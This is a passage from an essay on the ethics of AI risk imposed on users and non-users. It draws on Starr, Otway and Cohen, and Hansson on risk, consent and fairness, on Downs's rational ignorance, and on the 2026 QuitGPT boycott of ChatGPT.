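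### Risks that other people choose

Nobody asks the user whether he accepts the gamble, although the discussion so far has treated it as his choice. People often object more to a danger that someone else imposes on them than to one they choose, even if both are equally likely to kill them.

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their economic benefits, assuming that society had reached a reasonable balance between the two by trial and error. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he concluded that, for the same benefit, the public would accept risks from voluntary activities such as skiing about 1,000 times as great as those from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives.

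Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and found his ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks speculative. Starr's line for involuntary risks rested on four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit, so its position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen fitted new lines to the data, the lines for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them. Starr's benefit estimates were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another method.

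Otway and Cohen still thought that being able to avoid or control a risk is important to whether people accept it. Slovic and colleagues report that later surveys found other qualities, linked to dread and unfamiliarity, that also affect which risks people accept. People may therefore tolerate much less risk from an out-of-control AI than from a danger they choose. But their attitudes don't settle how much risk others should be allowed to impose on them.

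On that moral question, Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, but that good reasons can override it. Otherwise nobody could drive, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians. He tries several rules for when the right can be overridden.

The first rule permits a risk if the total benefits outweigh it. Hansson rejects this because it would let a factory poison its neighbours as long as customers elsewhere gained enough. A second rule permits a risk only if the person who bears it gains more than she risks. That would ban almost all traffic, since strangers' car journeys put her at risk without benefiting her. A third rule lets people trade equal risks, so each person may drive because others may. But it doesn't allow trades between different risks, such as when a woman lives near a factory whose product she never buys, while buying from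 another factory that pollutes someone else's town.

Hansson's fourth rule permits such exchanges if the whole system of risks works to each person's advantage. He still finds it too weak, because it would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final proposal therefore also requires the system to be fair, so that everyone who bears a risk gets a just share of the advantages.

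The last two rules differ in the case of the user and the developer. At a risk of 0.5%, both gain on balance, the user by about 0.5 and the developer by about 9.5, so the fourth rule would permit the risk. The final rule also requires the benefits to be shared fairly, and here the developer would keep 19 times as much as the user although both risk their lives. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and doesn't say what counts as a fair share, so it can't settle the matter by itself. But it does require the developer to justify the risk to the user, and citing the benefits to humanity as a whole wouldn't be enough.

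### Whether using a chatbot counts as consent

A developer might answer that users have agreed to the risk by choosing to use AI. Consent often does matter. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, treats it as clear that we may impose some risks on a person only if she consents, and others even if she doesn't. For example, a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, but drivers don't need permission from the pedestrians they put at risk.

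Users do consent to some of the risks. A man who reads a notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes and then asks it about a rash has accepted the chance of a wrong answer, and he can ask a doctor instead. His consent is more doubtful when he doesn't understand what he is agreeing to, such as what a company may do with his messages, or when his employer requires him to use AI.

The case that a user has consented to long-run risk is much weaker. He would face that risk even if he closed his account, so keeping it open doesn't show that he accepts the risk. Switching on a lamp isn't consent to breathe the power station's smoke. At most, users share a little of the responsibility, because their subscriptions help pay for more powerful AI. That is a reason for a user to think about what he supports, but it doesn't give a company permission to endanger him.

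Asking everyone for explicit consent wouldn't work either. Hansson points out that if each person could veto every risk, we would all block one another's cars and heating. We also can't easily work out what reasonable people would agree to, because their attitudes to risk differ. One might accept any gamble with a good average result, while another might refuse any chance of disaster. A society can still decide by vote, but people who lose the vote haven't consented.

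People who don't use chatbots face the same long-run risk as those who do. If a non-user gains nothing from AI, the rule in the first example gives her a limit of zero (0 ÷ 100). Like the factory's neighbour who never buys its product, she has a stronger complaint than a user does. She may gain from medicines that AI helps to discover, but so would users. So if smaller gains give users reason to be more troubled than developers, they give non-users reason to be more troubled still.

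Consent also matters less where a company can compensate people for the harm. McCarthy notes that someone who imposes a risk may have to compensate the people it hurts. Companies or governments could pay a driver who lost his job to a self-driving truck, at least for his lost wages. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Only prevention can protect people from that risk, so it matters more how cautious developers are.

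### Those who can do more should worry more

Developers can redesign a system, delay its release or report a problem, and most users can't. If concern means paying attention and taking care, developers should therefore be more concerned than users. Developers also helped create the danger, and as Hansson says, it makes a moral difference whether people risk their own lives or someone else's to earn a fortune for themselves.

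An engineer may say that someone else would take over her work if she resigned, and the head of a company may say that a rival would catch up if the company slowed down. These excuses have some force, since both people have less influence than their jobs suggest. But both still have far more influence than a subscriber, and the head of a company can also call for rules that would bind its rivals.

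The argument therefore shows that developers have a greater duty to act, but not that users have less at stake. A surgeon is responsible for the operation, but the patient has more to lose, and has even more reason to worry if the surgeon is careless. Similarly, users shouldn't feel reassured just because developers *ought* to be very concerned about AI. They need some evidence that developers are concerned and act on that concern.

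### When ignorance is reasonable

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the American economist Anthony Downs explained why a sensible voter might know little about politics. Becoming well informed takes time, and because a single vote almost never decides an election, the voter who spends that time gets almost none of the benefit. Later writers called this "rational ignorance", and it applies to AI as well.

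Suppose a woman values her time at $20 an hour and would need to read for ten hours to find out which candidate has the better policy on AI. The better policy would lower her chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10,000 to her at Jones's value of $10 million for a life. If her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the expected benefit to her of voting for the right candidate is a tenth of a cent, far less than the $200 worth of time she would spend reading.

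That conclusion changes if she cares about other people. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points for 340 million Americans would save 340,000 lives on average. A one in 10 million chance of doing that is equivalent to saving 0.034 lives, worth $340,000 at the same price. Even if ten hours of reading raised her chance of choosing the right candidate by only one percentage point, the reading would be worth $3,400 to the country.

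These figures are invented, and they assume that the candidates differ on AI. If neither would do anything about the risk, her reading would achieve nothing at the election. But the calculation shows that Downs's argument justifies ignorance in someone who votes only for her own benefit, and is weaker for the many people who vote partly for the good of others. She can also save effort by following a well-informed friend or organisation, as long as she chooses carefully.

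Users can take the danger of AI seriously without feeling afraid most of the time. A critic could object that learning about AI is worthwhile but worrying about it isn't, because worry can spoil a person's sleep and work without making extinction any less likely. Worry might also lead someone to reject a useful tool, such as a chatbot that could help her understand a diagnosis. These are good reasons not to want users to be *frightened*, but a person can fit a smoke alarm, check the battery twice a year and otherwise forget about fires. Similarly, most Americans already worry little about AI from day to day while wanting the government to control it.

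### Harms that are already happening

A user with an hour a week for AI risk could spend it on extinction or on harms that are already happening. There is a good case for the second, since people are losing money to voice fraud now, whereas extinction may never happen. The user can also do more about fraud. She and her mother need only a minute to agree on a code word for emergency phone calls, and it may prevent a theft.

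Hansson describes a wider preference for victims we can identify. Societies spend far more on rescuing trapped miners than on preventing the same number of deaths among people nobody can name. He finds this hard to defend because the suffering is the same. But he mentions that we may have stronger duties to particular people than to strangers. A daughter's duty to protect her mother from fraud is one example, but it doesn't entitle her to ignore a danger to everyone, including her mother.

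Present harms can be hard to see too. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. About five more people fall ill, but the increase is too small to distinguish from chance, and none of the patients can know whether the chemical was to blame. If faulty software made landlords reject more flat-hunters, an increase of the same size would be equally hard to notice. People who focus on "real" harms can therefore end up focusing on those with visible victims.

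Experiments have found little sign that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms, but people have limited time for both. Most users can do more about present harms than about extinction, so it makes sense for them to spend more of that time on present harms. That is no reason for them to be less concerned than developers, since many of these harms fall mainly on people outside AI companies. For example, truck drivers and illustrators may lose their incomes to the technology that engineers depend on for theirs.

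### What users can do together

One customer who cancels a $20 monthly subscription costs OpenAI $240 a year, which the company won't notice, but a million would cost it $240 million. Each customer may still be tempted to leave the cancelling to others, because he can then keep the chatbot and still benefit from the boycott.

Users tried a boycott in early 2026. At the end of February, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and OpenAI made a deal instead, worth up to $200 million according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. A campaign called QuitGPT asked people to stop using ChatGPT and accused Sam Altman of "putting us all at risk of lethal AI" for the sake of profit (Euronews, 2026). Hansson's factory neighbours made much the same complaint, that some people were gaining from a risk to others.

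Many customers reacted quickly. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On 28 February, Americans' deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the day before, compared with a typical daily change of 9%. Downloads of Claude rose by 51% that day, while new downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% and then by 5% the next day.

The size of the boycott is much less certain. The OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) gives more than 1.5 million participants, in an AI-written summary. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* gives a higher figure, based on website pledges, social media shares and app data. That method may count the same person several times, and someone who shares a post hasn't necessarily cancelled anything.

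Even 2.5 million people would be only about 0.2% of the 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users at the end of the year. About one in twelve users paid for it by then. If the same share of boycotters paid, losing those 208,000 or so customers at $20 a month would cost OpenAI $50 million a year, a quarter of the contract's maximum value. The loss could be higher, because people who feel strongly about ChatGPT may be more likely to pay for it, or much lower if most boycotters soon came back.

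The app figures measure what customers did, not whether OpenAI changed its plans. The boycott was also about weapons and surveillance, so it is only indirect evidence of what customers could do about long-run risk. Those who moved to Claude switched to another company that builds some of the most capable AI. They may have rewarded it for refusing a contract, which could encourage other companies to do the same, but they didn't slow the technology down.

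Voters, unlike customers, could bring about a law that binds every company at once. Such a law would remove the developer's fear in the earlier example that a rival would overtake her during a delay, at least if the rival was in the same country. The November 2026 midterms showed that many voters care about AI data centres, but not that the issue decides seats. A vote counts for more in a town deciding whether to allow a data centre, where a few hundred people can change the result. Residents can protect themselves from noise and higher electricity bills by voting against it, but the company may build the same data centre in the next county, and the long-run risk would be no smaller.
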